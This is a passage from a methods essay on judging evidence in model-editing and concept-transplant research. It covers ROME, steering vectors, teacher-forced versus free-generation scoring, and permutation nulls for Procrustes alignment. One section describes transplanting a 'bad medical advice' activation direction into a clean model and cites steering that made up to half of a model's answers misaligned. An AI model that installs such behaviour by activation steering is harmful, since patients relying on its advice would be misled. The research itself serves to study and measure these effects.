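# Evidence standards for model-editing and transplant claims: null baselines, seeds, held-out concepts and records

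## What editing and transplant claims say, and how they can be wrong

Model editing means altering a trained neural network to change one fact, concept or behaviour while leaving the rest as it was. A transplant is an edit that takes a concept from one model, the donor, and puts it into another, the recipient. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, use both techniques as evidence. If altering one matrix makes a model place a building in a different city, that supports a view of where the model stores such facts. If a concept taken from one model works in another, the two may have organised what they learned in a similar way. Many of these results rest on a few concepts, a single run and a score that noise could also produce, so readers need to know exactly what the researchers claim and what else might explain the score.

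### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Its weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same from prompt to prompt. Its activations are the intermediate results it computes for each prompt. An edit to the weights therefore lasts until someone reverses it, whereas an edit to the activations works only while someone keeps applying it.

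Nearly all current language models are transformers, which compute in a stack of layers. Each token has a vector, typically a list of thousands of numbers, that starts as a code for the token itself. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it to the vector. Part of the update comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and part from a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. The running sum is called the residual stream, and the model computes its output from its final value. A list of 4,000 numbers is also a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, so researchers speak of directions, angles and rotations inside a model.

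### Three operations

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) is the classic method for editing a fact in a model's weights. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls facts such as the Space Needle's location in Seattle. They ran the model on a prompt, ran it again with noise added to the subject's name, and then restored single activations from the first run to see which ones brought back the right answer. The decisive activations were in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, and the feed-forward networks contributed most to them.

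ROME treats a weight matrix in such a network as a memory in which a key retrieves a value. The key is the activation pattern that "Space Needle" produces. The researchers search for a value that makes the later layers output "Paris", then alter the matrix so that the key retrieves that value, disturbing the rest of the memory as little as possible. The result is narrower than the phrase "editing a fact" suggests. Meng and colleagues point out that the reverse statement, from Seattle's iconic landmark to the name Space Needle, needs its own edit.

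Adding a concept vector changes a model's activations but not its weights. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. When they added the difference to the residual stream, the model continued "I hate you because" as a declaration of love. Adding a wedding vector at the best layer of GPT-2 XL raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%.

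Later work averages over many more texts. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) uses matched stories written by language models, one showing a concept and the other its opposite. The concept's vector is the difference between the average activations of the two groups. A researcher can add such a vector to a model's activations to change what it writes (steering), or measure how far a text's activations point along the vector without changing anything (probing).

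Carrying a concept vector from donor to recipient takes one more step. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, give the reason: the two models' activations lie in spaces with different dimensions and different axes. The two hundredth number in one model's vector has no particular relation to the two hundredth in the other's. Researchers therefore fit an alignment map. They run both models on the same words or sentences, pair up the activations, and look for a function that carries the donor's half of each pair close to the recipient's half. Often they allow only a rotation, which turns the whole cloud of points without stretching it, and find it by a standard method named orthogonal Procrustes. ("Alignment" here is a matter of geometry and has nothing to do with human values.)

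Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, transplanted a concept from Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, into Qwen3-VL-2B, which also takes images. For each word, they computed the direction that most raises a model's tendency to produce it. They fitted a rotation from the donor's directions to the recipient's on 1,446 words, leaving out "elephant" and "dog". They then rotated the donor's "elephant minus dog" vector and added it to the recipient's activations for a photograph of a dog. The recipient's answer changed from "dog" to "elephant". In another test, they put two photographs side by side and added the vector to one side only. Over 24 pairs of objects and four donor models, the recipient named the new object on that side alone in 92% of tests.

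### Five claims under one headline

"The concept transfers from model A to model B" can stand for any of these:

1. The two activation spaces match geometrically once the map has turned one onto the other.
2. The edit changes the recipient's behaviour.
3. It changes the intended behaviour and little else.
4. The method works for concepts that nobody used in fitting the map.
5. The result comes back in a new run.

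Suppose a team wants to transplant the concept *harbour* from a donor model to a recipient. It collects vectors for fifty nouns, including harbour, in both models, fits a rotation, and finds that the rotated donor vectors lie close to the recipient's own. The team then adds the rotated harbour vector to the recipient, asks for short stories, and gets the same stories as before. This can happen despite the close match because the match is an average over all directions, and the recipient's later layers may make little use of the directions on which the two models agree.

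Published results show milder versions of the same gap. Murphy and Brostow found that image models trained without labels resemble language models in their activations, but the directions that move the output do not appear to line up. Sadeghi and Becker transferred directions for truthfulness and sentiment between three language models. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance performance of the recipient's own probes, and the transferred steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 pairs. Nine of the twelve pairs were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had set beforehand, so this is only a tendency. It is still enough reason not to treat a good reading score as proof of an effect on behaviour.

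An edit can change the intended behaviour and also affect unrelated outputs. The recipient's stories might fill with boats and quays, but its recipe for lentil soup might also call for seawater. Meng and colleagues saw something similar when they edited facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, by fine-tuning it (ordinary further training) on the new statement. The edit succeeded in 100% of cases, but the model also gave wrong answers to nearly 90% of the test prompts about neighbouring subjects, where its answers should not have changed.

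Spillover can also be subtle. When Murphy and Brostow moved word vectors into image classifiers that had not been trained on text, the target category shared two-thirds of its gain with its siblings in WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. Transplanting "elephant" may therefore partly mean transplanting a broader concept such as "large animal".

The team lowers the strength until the recipe is sound again and the stories still contain boats. But *harbour* was one of the fifty nouns used to fit the map. When the team tries *desert*, which was not, the stories contain no sand. The team has shown only that the map can reproduce a concept it was fitted on.

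So the team fits a new map on several thousand words and tests it on twenty held-out words. It works for "desert" and most of the others. Then a colleague repeats the work with a fresh sample of words and sentences, and the effect disappears. The likelihood of this varies widely. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026), the success rate of one steering-transfer method had a standard deviation across runs of about one percentage point for some pairs of models and 11 to 15 points for others. When the standard deviation is 15 points, the same method can look respectable in one run and useless in another.

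Whether a result replicates also depends on which part of it the claim needs. Scherbakov and colleagues found that a concept vector made from only eight stories on each side already sorts unseen stories well. Yet two such vectors, made from different stories, had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. This may be good enough for a monitor that flags deceptive text, but not for a claim to have found *the* direction of deception. More data solved the problem here, as vectors from two halves of a set of 1,000 stories per side agreed almost perfectly.

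The five claims are listed in this order for convenience, and a result can support a later claim without supporting every earlier one. A vector may steer a recipient well even though the two spaces match poorly overall, and a team can repeat a purely geometric finding in ten runs without testing behaviour.

### Rival explanations

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis marked some regions of its brain as responsive. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases from neural networks. One demonstration used an untrained language model with random weights. A simple probe on its activations for 300 sentences from film reviews could still tell favourable sentences from unfavourable ones to some degree, so the procedure may give a good score to any network, trained or not.

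Comparisons between models can go wrong in the same way. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that many common similarity measures give a positive score to two unrelated sets of activations. For measures that compare whole activation spaces, this score rises as the models get wider relative to the number of test items.

The remedy is a null baseline, which is the range of scores that the same procedure gives when the claimed effect is absent. A researcher can shuffle which donor word goes with which recipient word, repeat the whole analysis many times, and check whether the real pairing scores better than the shuffled ones. Gröger and colleagues did this for earlier evidence that networks converge on a shared model of reality. The convergence largely disappeared on whole-space measures, but the networks' representations still matched on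 which items are close neighbours.

A control is a comparison run in which the researcher removes or replaces one ingredient and keeps the others. For a transplant, the obvious control is a random vector of the same size, because a hard enough push in any direction will change what a model writes. Comparing the transplant with the recipient's own vector for the concept is also useful because it shows how large an effect was possible. Without that comparison, a reader could mistake a partial transfer for a complete one. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) includes both comparisons, and so does Murphy and Brostow's evaluation. In the side-by-side photographs, their transplant scored 92%, compared with 100% for the recipient's own vector and 0% for a rotation fitted on shuffled words. In the text-free image classifiers, however, the transplanted vector reached only 23% of the own vector's effect.

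A result can also be specific to one run. Programs draw random numbers when they set initial weights, order the training data or sample text, and a seed is the number that fixes all those draws. Running a program again with the same seed and set-up should give the same result, which shows that the computation is repeatable but not whether the result was due to luck. Checking for luck requires running it with other seeds, and this tests only the random choices those seeds control. Fitting the map again on another sample of words, for example, doesn't test the random choices made when the two models were trained, and few groups can afford to train a large model a second time.

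The result may also hold only for the items used to fit the map. A rotation in 4,000 dimensions has about eight million adjustable numbers, and fifty nouns are too few to determine them. The map can therefore nearly align those fifty pairs even if the pairing is arbitrary. Running ten more seeds would not reveal this, because every refit on the same nouns can overfit in the same way. A held-out test does reveal it. The team sets some concepts aside before it starts, does not use them for fitting or tuning, and scores the finished method on them alone.

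Finally, the reported run may be the best of many. A team doing a transplant can choose the layer, the strength, the prompts and the concept itself. If it tries twenty independent settings of an edit that does nothing, and each has a 5% chance of passing for a success, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Milder selection is routine. Agarwal's 2026 comparison of steering across five models took the best strength for each pair. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports that the transferred directions won 71.0% of the time, against 68.0% for the models' own directions and 65.7% for the baseline, and that the advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Picking the best strength might produce a lead of a few points by itself, unless the comparison runs were selected in the same way. Selection is also the hardest of these explanations to check from outside, because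 a published run looks the same whether it was the only one or the best of forty, and the team may not have kept the logs that would show which it was.

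## Measuring whether an edit worked

Papers on editing facts in a model, such as moving the Space Needle to Paris, usually report three scores. Efficacy, also called reliability, is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer to the prompt used in the edit. Generalization is the same share for paraphrases of that prompt. Specificity, or locality, covers prompts about other subjects, where the edit should have changed nothing. *BetaEdit* (2026), which describes an editing method, still reports these three scores after up to 10,000 successive edits.

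All three leave open what it means for a model to "give" an answer, and the results depend heavily on how researchers settle that.

### How a program decides that an answer is right

CounterFact is a collection of false statements that Meng and colleagues built to test ROME. It is usually scored by comparing the probabilities the model gives two answers after a prompt, without having the model write anything. If an edit changes a landmark's location from Seattle to Paris, it succeeds when "Paris" is more probable than "Seattle". A model that gives Paris 2%, Seattle 1% and the rest to other words passes. Specificity is tested with prompts about other things in Seattle, and the edit passes if "Seattle" is still more probable than "Paris", even if the model's first choice is now "Ohio".

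ZsRE, a set of factual questions, supplies no old answer to compare with, so researchers count how many tokens of the reference answer the model reproduces. They often do this under teacher forcing, a technique borrowed from training. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) sets out the difference from ordinary writing. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y^*$ the correct answer and $\hat{y}$ the model's own output. The model's choice for token $j$ is

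$$\hat{y}_j = \arg\max_v \; p(v \mid x, y^*_{<j}) \quad \text{under teacher forcing}$$

$$\hat{y}_j = \arg\max_v \; p(v \mid x, \hat{y}_{<j}) \quad \text{when it writes freely.}$$

Under teacher forcing, the model sees the correct preceding tokens at every step, even if its own predictions were wrong. When it generates freely, it continues from its own output, including any mistakes.

Suppose the correct answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", and count each word as one token. A model with no information about the person gets the first word wrong. The scoring program then supplies "Massachusetts", and the model predicts the other three words correctly because the phrase is common, so it scores 75%.

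Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* They put 2,000 of ZsRE's specificity questions to Llama-3-8B-Instruct before any edit. A second language model judged that only about a third of the answers agreed with the dataset. The token score under teacher forcing was 40.6% on the questions the model had right, only three points higher than the 37.6% on those it had wrong. Requiring the whole reference string did not help, because the model then scored 0.5% even on the facts it knew, mostly for wording them differently. Liu, Xu and colleagues propose dropping the reference answers and comparing the model before and after the edit, for instance by the divergence between its next-token probabilities.

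Efficacy has the same defect. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct already scored 45.7% under teacher forcing and 18.1% when it wrote freely. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME that restricts each weight change to protect other knowledge, raised these scores to 96.2% and 78.0%, a gain of about 50 points with teacher forcing and 60 without it. Teacher forcing inflates scores, but removing it does not necessarily shrink the improvement. Readers can check this only if a paper reports the unedited model's score, which is the simplest null baseline for an editing metric.

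### From 96% to 39%

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested how much of the reported success remains when an edited model has to answer questions in the ordinary way. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from the public collections Natural Questions (real Google searches), TriviaQA and SimpleQA. One entry asks whom Grete Stern married and gives the answer "Horacio Coppola". Each entry also includes a paraphrase of the question written by GPT-4 and an unrelated question from ZsRE. The team edited each model only on questions it had got wrong, between 10,213 and 12,715 per model, and made each edit on a fresh copy of the model.

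Across six methods and three models of 7 to 8 billion weights, efficacy on QAEdit averaged 95.6% with the usual scoring and 38.9% with the scoring that researchers use for question answering. Efficacy also fell on the older sets, from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, so the new questions in QAEdit were not the main reason for the drop.

The two scoring methods differ in four ways. Customary scoring gives the model the bare question, applies teacher forcing, cuts the output at the length of the correct answer and counts matching tokens. The stricter method puts a short instruction before the question, lets the model write until it stops, and has another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the result. To isolate the effect of each difference, Yang and colleagues varied one at a time, using Llama-3-8b and 3,000 random QAEdit questions.

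They ran five methods here, since MEND, the sixth, does not fit this model's architecture. FT-M is fine-tuning on the tokens of the new answer. MEMIT extends ROME to several layers and many facts. GRACE leaves the weights alone and keeps its edits in a lookup table that it consults by activation. WISE keeps edits in a side memory and routes questions to it. Placed end to end, the comparisons give the following efficacy in percent:

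| Scoring (each row keeps the changes above it) | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customary | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Instruction before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Free writing instead of teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Judge instead of token match | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Model stops by itself | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

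Adding one line of instruction to the prompt cuts GRACE's score by more than half, presumably because the altered prompt no longer matches any entry in its table.

The size of each drop depends on the order in which the test conditions are changed, so no single figure measures "the effect of teacher forcing". With bare questions, FT-M's score did not fall when the model wrote freely instead of being teacher-forced, but it fell 80 points (from 100.0% to 20.2%) when the model could also write past the end of the answer. With the instruction in place, the same two changes lowered the score by 14 and 22 points.

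Much of the damage is in the text a model generates after the right answer. One edited model named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first Nobel laureate in physics and then kept repeating his name. Another answered "April 1st" and then added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. Whether these outputs count as failed edits depends on the claim. When Yang and colleagues let the model answer bare questions freely but cut the text at the length of the target, the judge accepted 95.4% of ROME's answers. That is decent evidence about where a model stores a fact, but someone who claims to have corrected a model that people will use should report the 55.6%.

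Everything above concerns single edits. After 1,000 successive edits on QAEdit, efficacy under the strict scoring averaged 9.3% across all methods and models, and most of that average came from FT-M, which scored 40.5%. GRACE kept locality at 100% throughout, but its efficacy was about 2%. An edit that does nothing also has perfect locality, so a locality score means little without an efficacy score.

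### Prompts to which the new answer is wrong

Even when the model writes freely and a good judge scores the output, the tests can miss a bad edit, because the new answer is the correct reply to every efficacy and paraphrase prompt. One CounterFact edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. A crude edit could make the model write "English" after any sentence containing her name. It would score perfectly on efficacy, on generalization because every paraphrase contains her name, and on specificity because those prompts are about other people.

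*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that current methods come close to this. ROME and its descendants compute a change $\Delta$ to the weight matrix $W$ that brings $(W+\Delta)k$ close to $m$, where $k$ is the key for the subject's name and $m$ is the value that produces the new answer. The full objective has a term that protects unrelated facts, but none that covers sentences about Darrieux where "English" is the wrong reply. An edit can therefore satisfy the objective by linking her name to the word "English". The paper compares this with adversarial attacks on image classifiers, in which adding a little meaningless noise to an image changes its label from "panda" to "gibbon".

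The team made 2,000 edits with each of nine methods on four datasets, and then negated the prompts. After an edit that changes Danielle Darrieux's mother language to English, a model that has learned the new fact shouldn't complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". On an extended version of CounterFact, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the edited answer to 67 to 77% of negated prompts, depending on the method, compared with 96 to 98% of ordinary ones. On ZsRE, the figure for negated prompts was 83 to 89%. In the reverse experiment, after an edit with the statement that her language is *not* English, the model still tended to answer "English" to the plain question.

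On Wiki-Counterfact, the same model gave the edited answer to only 4 to 8% of negated prompts, so the paper's claim that every method collapses on every dataset is too broad, although the reverse experiment still produced the edited answer in 34 to 56% of cases. Negation is also hard for language models in general. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models wrongly flag negated statements as hallucinations, and that applying AlphaEdit to negated facts did not solve the problem. A negation test therefore also needs the unedited model's answers, because if the model already wrote "French" after "is not", the edit did not cause all of the failure.

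In a second test, Liu and colleagues asked the model whether a statement of the new fact was true or false. On the extended CounterFact, Llama answered "true" in 46 to 77% of cases, with AlphaEdit scoring highest. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so in only 27 to 37%, although the efficacy of the same edits was 65 to 94%. An edit with no effect would score zero rather than 50%, because the team excluded statements that the model had called true both before and after the edit.

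This test also lacks negative examples. It counts only the answer "true", so a model that the edits had pushed into calling everything true would score 100%. Qwen's results on the MQuAKE dataset look odd enough to check for this, since it scored 74% after edits by the EMMET method and 12 to 17% after edits by the other eight methods. Adding false statements about the same subjects would show whether the model was calling everything true.

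The probability comparison can be lenient. In the same experiments, after EMMET edited Qwen on Wiki-Counterfact, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 62.6% of cases, but the model produced it exactly in only 10.8%.

### What survives stricter tests

Some edits hold up fairly well. AlphaEdit scored 78.0% in free writing, and Gu and colleagues report that a judge gave it 84.4%, compared with 34.0% for the unedited model. The same judge gave two other recent methods, RLEdit and UltraEdit, only 58.9% and 56.6%.

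Gu and colleagues then made the test harder with a multiple-choice question that offered the model its original answer and the edited one. One version added "uncertain" as a third option. Models often failed to choose an answer they had just written. One edited model wrote "DC Universe" when asked freely but picked its old answer, "New Gods", from the list. Gu and colleagues call this surface compliance and take it to mean that the edit never replaced the old memory. But the result may show only that the two formats disagree, since the experiment doesn't establish that the multiple-choice format is the one that shows what the model has stored. Either way, a claim to have changed the fact should hold in both formats.

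Several developers have since adopted the stricter scoring. *EtCon* (2025) has its edited models reason step by step and gives the judge the complete output. *CrispEdit* (2026) follows the protocol of Yang and colleagues with and without the instruction, but caps answers at 40 tokens. It also adds five tests of general ability. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) adds prompts that cast doubt on the new fact, including one that asserts the old fact and asks the model to reconsider. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) still lists superficial editing, in which the output changes but the model can't reason from the new fact, as an open problem.

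### Scores that cannot fail

Some checks give the desired result whatever the edit does. Suppose a team transplants the concept *harbour* by adding a vector $v$ to the recipient's activation $h$, then reports that the edited activation is more similar to $v$. Adding $v$ guarantees that increase. If $h$ has length 100 and is at a right angle to $v$, adding a $v$ of length 50 raises the cosine between them from 0 to 0.45. Adding a random vector of length 50 raises the cosine with *that* vector by the same amount. The check can catch a bug, such as an edit at the wrong layer, but it provides no evidence that $v$ represents harbours or that the recipient uses it.

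Measuring a few layers later does not fully solve the problem, because the added vector remains in the residual stream unless later layers write something that cancels it.

Tests of weight edits can also be circular. If a researcher solves for a $\Delta$ that brings $(W+\Delta)k$ close to $m$, confirming that the two are close only checks the algebra. Efficacy on the original prompt is partly circular too, because ROME searches for an $m$ that produces "Paris" on that prompt, so a high score mostly confirms that the search succeeded. Paraphrases are the first prompts on which the search doesn't largely determine the result.

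Circularity is harder to spot when the check uses a probe. If a team computes a concept vector from a set of texts, trains a probe on the same texts and then uses the probe to confirm the transplant, the two will agree because both summarise the same data. A probe trained on other texts is better, and it should respond more strongly to the transplant than to a random vector of equal length. A team can easily test any check for circularity by running a vector for an unrelated concept through the whole procedure. If that vector passes just as well, the check is not evidence for the claim.

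### A collapsed margin and nine safe answers

A score can mislead even when it isn't circular. In 2026 a researcher ran the same medical prompts through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a copy fine-tuned to give bad medical advice, then took the difference between the two models' average activations. If this difference carried the bad behaviour, adding it to the original model's activations should make that model give bad advice too.

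The first measurement was a logit margin, the logit of the safe option in a multiple-choice question minus that of the unsafe one. Logits are the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. The second measurement used the model's written answers to 15 held-out questions, which another language model rated without being shown which condition each answer came from.

| Clean model with | Margin | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
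|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing added | +25.1 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| a random direction of equal size | +19.9 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| the bad-advice direction | −0.2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

Measured by the margin, the transplant had a huge effect that the random direction did not match, but nine of the 15 written answers remained safe. The random direction accounts for two of the five safe answers lost, and it produced only one fewer unsafe answer than the real direction. These counts are rough, since they come from one seed and 15 questions, but they show far less success than the margin does.

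The size of the margin is part of the explanation. On a single question, a margin of −0.2 means that the unsafe option gets about 55% of the probability that the two options share. The edit had removed a strong preference without creating a strong opposite one. A multiple-choice logit also concerns only one token in a fixed format, while advice to a patient runs to many tokens, and an edit that changes the first token may not change the rest.

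The margin also misranked attempts to fix the bad model. Over 36 questions, a system prompt that called for caution had a slightly better margin than three examples of safe answers (+12.7 against +11.7), but the examples led to 23 safe answers and the system prompt led to only 10.

Such directions can install a behaviour. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* reports that steering with a direction of the same kind made up to 50% of a model's answers misaligned with human values. A researcher can tell whether a direction has installed a behaviour only by reading the model's written answers.

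### What to fix before the first run

The choice of scoring method can change how editing methods rank. In the 3,000-question study, GRACE ranked second of five under customary scoring and last under strict scoring. A team that chooses its scoring method after seeing the results can therefore pick the one that favors a particular editing method. Writing down the measurements before making any edits protects against this.

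For free-form behaviour, the plan should give the prompts, the instruction around them, how the model picks its tokens, the stopping rule, the maximum length and the judge's rules. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) has a useful set of rules. Its judge grades by meaning, accepts a correct answer that comes late in the text, and does not guess how an unfinished sentence would have ended. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), the judge gives the lower score when in doubt, and gives zero to a model that states the edited fact and then retracts it. Judges are sensitive to the wording of their instructions, as Gu and colleagues warn, so people should grade a sample of the same answers by hand. The judge should not know which answers come from the edited model.

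Negative cases are prompts about the edited subject for which the new answer would be wrong. For the Space Needle, they include a negated sentence, a false statement the model should reject and a question about the tower's height. For a harbour transplant, they could be requests for stories set in a desert. Each result needs the unedited model's result on the same prompt for comparison.

Measuring side effects requires comparing the model before and after the edit, on unrelated prompts as well as general tests. *CrispEdit* uses 200 examples per test, which gives a standard error of about three points at a score of 70%, so it can miss small losses. General tests also miss changes in behavior they don't cover. The researcher with the medical models found three attention heads whose removal preserved the model's score on a science test but cut its agreeable answers from 99% to between 51% and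 82%. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) avoid this problem by training small models on artificial facts about roughly 120,000 subjects with six attributes each. They can then check directly how an edit affected the rest of the model's knowledge, but the data only loosely resemble natural language.

Finally, the plan should name one primary outcome and the result that would count as failure. For the harbour transplant, the primary outcome could be the share of freely written stories in which the judge finds a harbour, minus the share with a random vector of equal length. The team would measure this difference over concepts it kept out of the fit. It can report margins, similarities and probe readings as secondary results, but a good value on one of them shouldn't make the transplant count as a success if the stories don't change.

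## Testing an alignment between two models against chance

The team with the *harbour* transplant fits a rotation on fifty nouns and scores how closely the rotated donor vectors match the recipient's. Suppose the score is 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. That score means little without a null baseline, because fifty random vectors in 4,000 dimensions can be rotated onto fifty other random vectors with a score of about 0.997.

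### The best rotation and its score

The donor's vectors form a matrix $X$, with one row for each of $n$ items and one column for each of $d$ dimensions. The recipient's vectors form a matrix $Y$, with the items in the same order. (If the models differ in width, researchers first reduce both to a common number of dimensions.) Researchers then subtract each column's mean from its entries.

Orthogonal Procrustes looks for the matrix $Q$ that brings $XQ$ closest to $Y$, where $Q$ may rotate and reflect but not stretch. Closeness here is the sum of squared differences, $\|XQ-Y\|_F^2$. The symbol $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Multiplying out gives

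$$\|XQ-Y\|_F^2=\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\,\mathrm{tr}(Q^\top X^\top Y).$$

Rotation does not change lengths, so only the last term depends on $Q$, and the best $Q$ is the one that makes the trace largest. To find it, take the singular value decomposition $X^\top Y=U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ is diagonal with non-negative entries $\sigma_i$, the singular values. The trace then becomes

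$$\mathrm{tr}(Q^\top U\Sigma V^\top)=\sum_i z_{ii}\,\sigma_i,\qquad Z=V^\top Q^\top U.$$

$Z$ is orthogonal too, so none of its entries exceeds 1 and the sum cannot exceed $\sum_i\sigma_i$. It reaches that value when $Z$ is the identity, which means $Q=UV^\top$. The sum of the singular values is the nuclear norm, written $\|\cdot\|_*$. Dividing by the sizes of the two matrices gives a score between 0 and 1:

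$$s=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_*}{\|X\|_F\,\|Y\|_F}.$$

This is roughly the average cosine between a rotated donor vector and its partner in the recipient, with longer vectors counting for more.

Some papers report other scores from the same fit. Gröger and colleagues divide the distance left after the fit by the norm of $Y$ and subtract the result from 1. When $X$ and $Y$ have equal norms, that score is $1-\sqrt{2-2s}$, so an $s$ of 0.99 becomes 0.86 and an $s$ of 0.5 becomes 0. Comparing results across papers therefore requires knowing which score each one uses.

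### What unrelated vectors score

Twenty random vectors in 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, with a typical cosine of about ±0.04, and nearly equal in length. A rotation can therefore carry any such set almost exactly onto any other, in any order, so the fit is almost perfect whichever donor vector is paired with whichever recipient vector.

For independent, normally distributed noise, random matrix theory gives the size of the score when $n$ and $d$ are both fairly large:

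$$s\approx 1-\frac{n}{4d}\quad (n\le d),\qquad s\approx 0.85\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}\quad (n\gg d).$$

The second formula has a short derivation. Each entry of $X^\top Y$ is a sum of $n$ random products, so its typical size is $\sqrt n$. The singular values of a $d\times d$ matrix of such entries lie roughly between 0 and $2\sqrt{nd}$, and their average is $\frac{8}{3\pi}\sqrt{nd}\approx0.85\sqrt{nd}$. The $d$ singular values therefore sum to about $0.85\,d\sqrt{nd}$. Each Frobenius norm is about $\sqrt{nd}$, so the denominator is about $nd$ and the ratio is about $0.85\sqrt{d/n}$.

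In 768 dimensions, noise alone therefore scores about this much:

| Number of items | Score of pure noise |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.99 |
| 200 | 0.93 |
| 768 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 |
| 100,000 | 0.07 |

This short program draws such noise and should print values close to those in the table:

```python
import numpy as np
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)

def score(X, Y):
    X, Y = X - X.mean(0), Y - Y.mean(0)
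    s = np.linalg.svd(X.T @ Y, compute_uv=False)
    return s.sum() / (np.linalg.norm(X) * np.linalg.norm(Y))

for n in (20, 200, 768, 10_000, 100_000):
    X = rng.standard_normal((n, 768))
    Y = rng.standard_normal((n, 768))
    print(n, score(X, Y))
```

The noise score falls slowly as items are added. Lowering it to 0.1 takes about 72 items per dimension, or about 55,000 items for a model of this width.

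The formulas help with planning but can't replace a null computed on the real data. In real activations, a few directions usually carry most of the variance, so the vectors behave as if they had fewer dimensions than the model's width, and chance scores are lower than the table suggests.

### Four ways to simulate chance

Researchers can build a null baseline for this score in several ways, some of which test almost nothing. The table below shows four of these baselines for the 20 unrelated vectors, whose fitted score is 0.99.

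| Null | Score it gives | What a higher real score would show |
|---|---|---|
| Random rotation, no refit | 0.00 ± 0.01 | Fitting a map raises the score |
| Rotate the target, then refit | 0.99, identical to the fitted score | Nothing: any difference is a bug |
| Shuffle the pairs, then refit | 0.99 | Matching items correspond |
| Noise with matched covariance, then refit | 0.99 | Dimension and spectrum alone do not explain the score |

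A random rotation is the weakest baseline. Its expected score is zero, and the standard deviation is at most $1/\sqrt d$ for any data. For these vectors the standard deviation is 0.008, so the map fitted to pure noise scores more than a hundred standard deviations above the null. The comparison is unfair because only one of the two maps was fitted to the data. It becomes fair only if the researchers score the fitted map on concepts they left out of the fit.

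Rotating the target and refitting returns the original score on every draw, even though both sides now go through the same procedure. If $R$ is a rotation, $X^\top YR$ has exactly the same singular values as $X^\top Y$, and the new fit undoes $R$.

The permutation null leaves $X$ unchanged, shuffles the rows of $Y$ and repeats the whole fit. Shuffling preserves each point cloud's dimension, spread in every direction and outliers, and removes only the correspondence between items. If *harbour* is related to *boat* and *desert* in the same way in both models, the true pairing should score higher than the shuffled ones.

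With 20 items, the test has little power. Shuffled pairings of near-perpendicular vectors score 0.99, so even a perfect correspondence can score only 0.01 higher. If the real pairing doesn't beat the shuffles, the result is a non-detection, and it makes sense to collect more items.

Two models can also pass the test when they agree only on broad categories. Suppose half of the fifty nouns are animals and half are tools, and the models agree only on that division. The true pairing will still beat most shuffles, because a shuffle pairs many animals with tools. To claim that the models agree on individual animals, the team has to shuffle animals among animals and tools among tools.

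The fourth null replaces one side with random vectors that have the same mean and covariance (how the dimensions vary together). For scores computed from pairs, it usually gives much the same result as shuffling, because shuffling also preserves the covariance. It matters most for scores that don't use pairs, because shuffling the rows doesn't change them. Examples include measures of the shape that a set of concepts forms inside one model, and of how accurately a tool reconstructs a model's activations.

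### A shared mean and a shared ancestor

Two ordinary features of the data can raise a score without any match between concepts, and the first is the mean. Activations often have a large component that is the same for every input. If it makes up half of each vector's squared length, two unrelated words in one model have a cosine of about 0.5. A Procrustes fit without centring can rotate one model's mean onto the other's, which alone contributes about 0.5 to the score. In the example with 10,000 items, noise would then score about 0.62 rather than 0.23.

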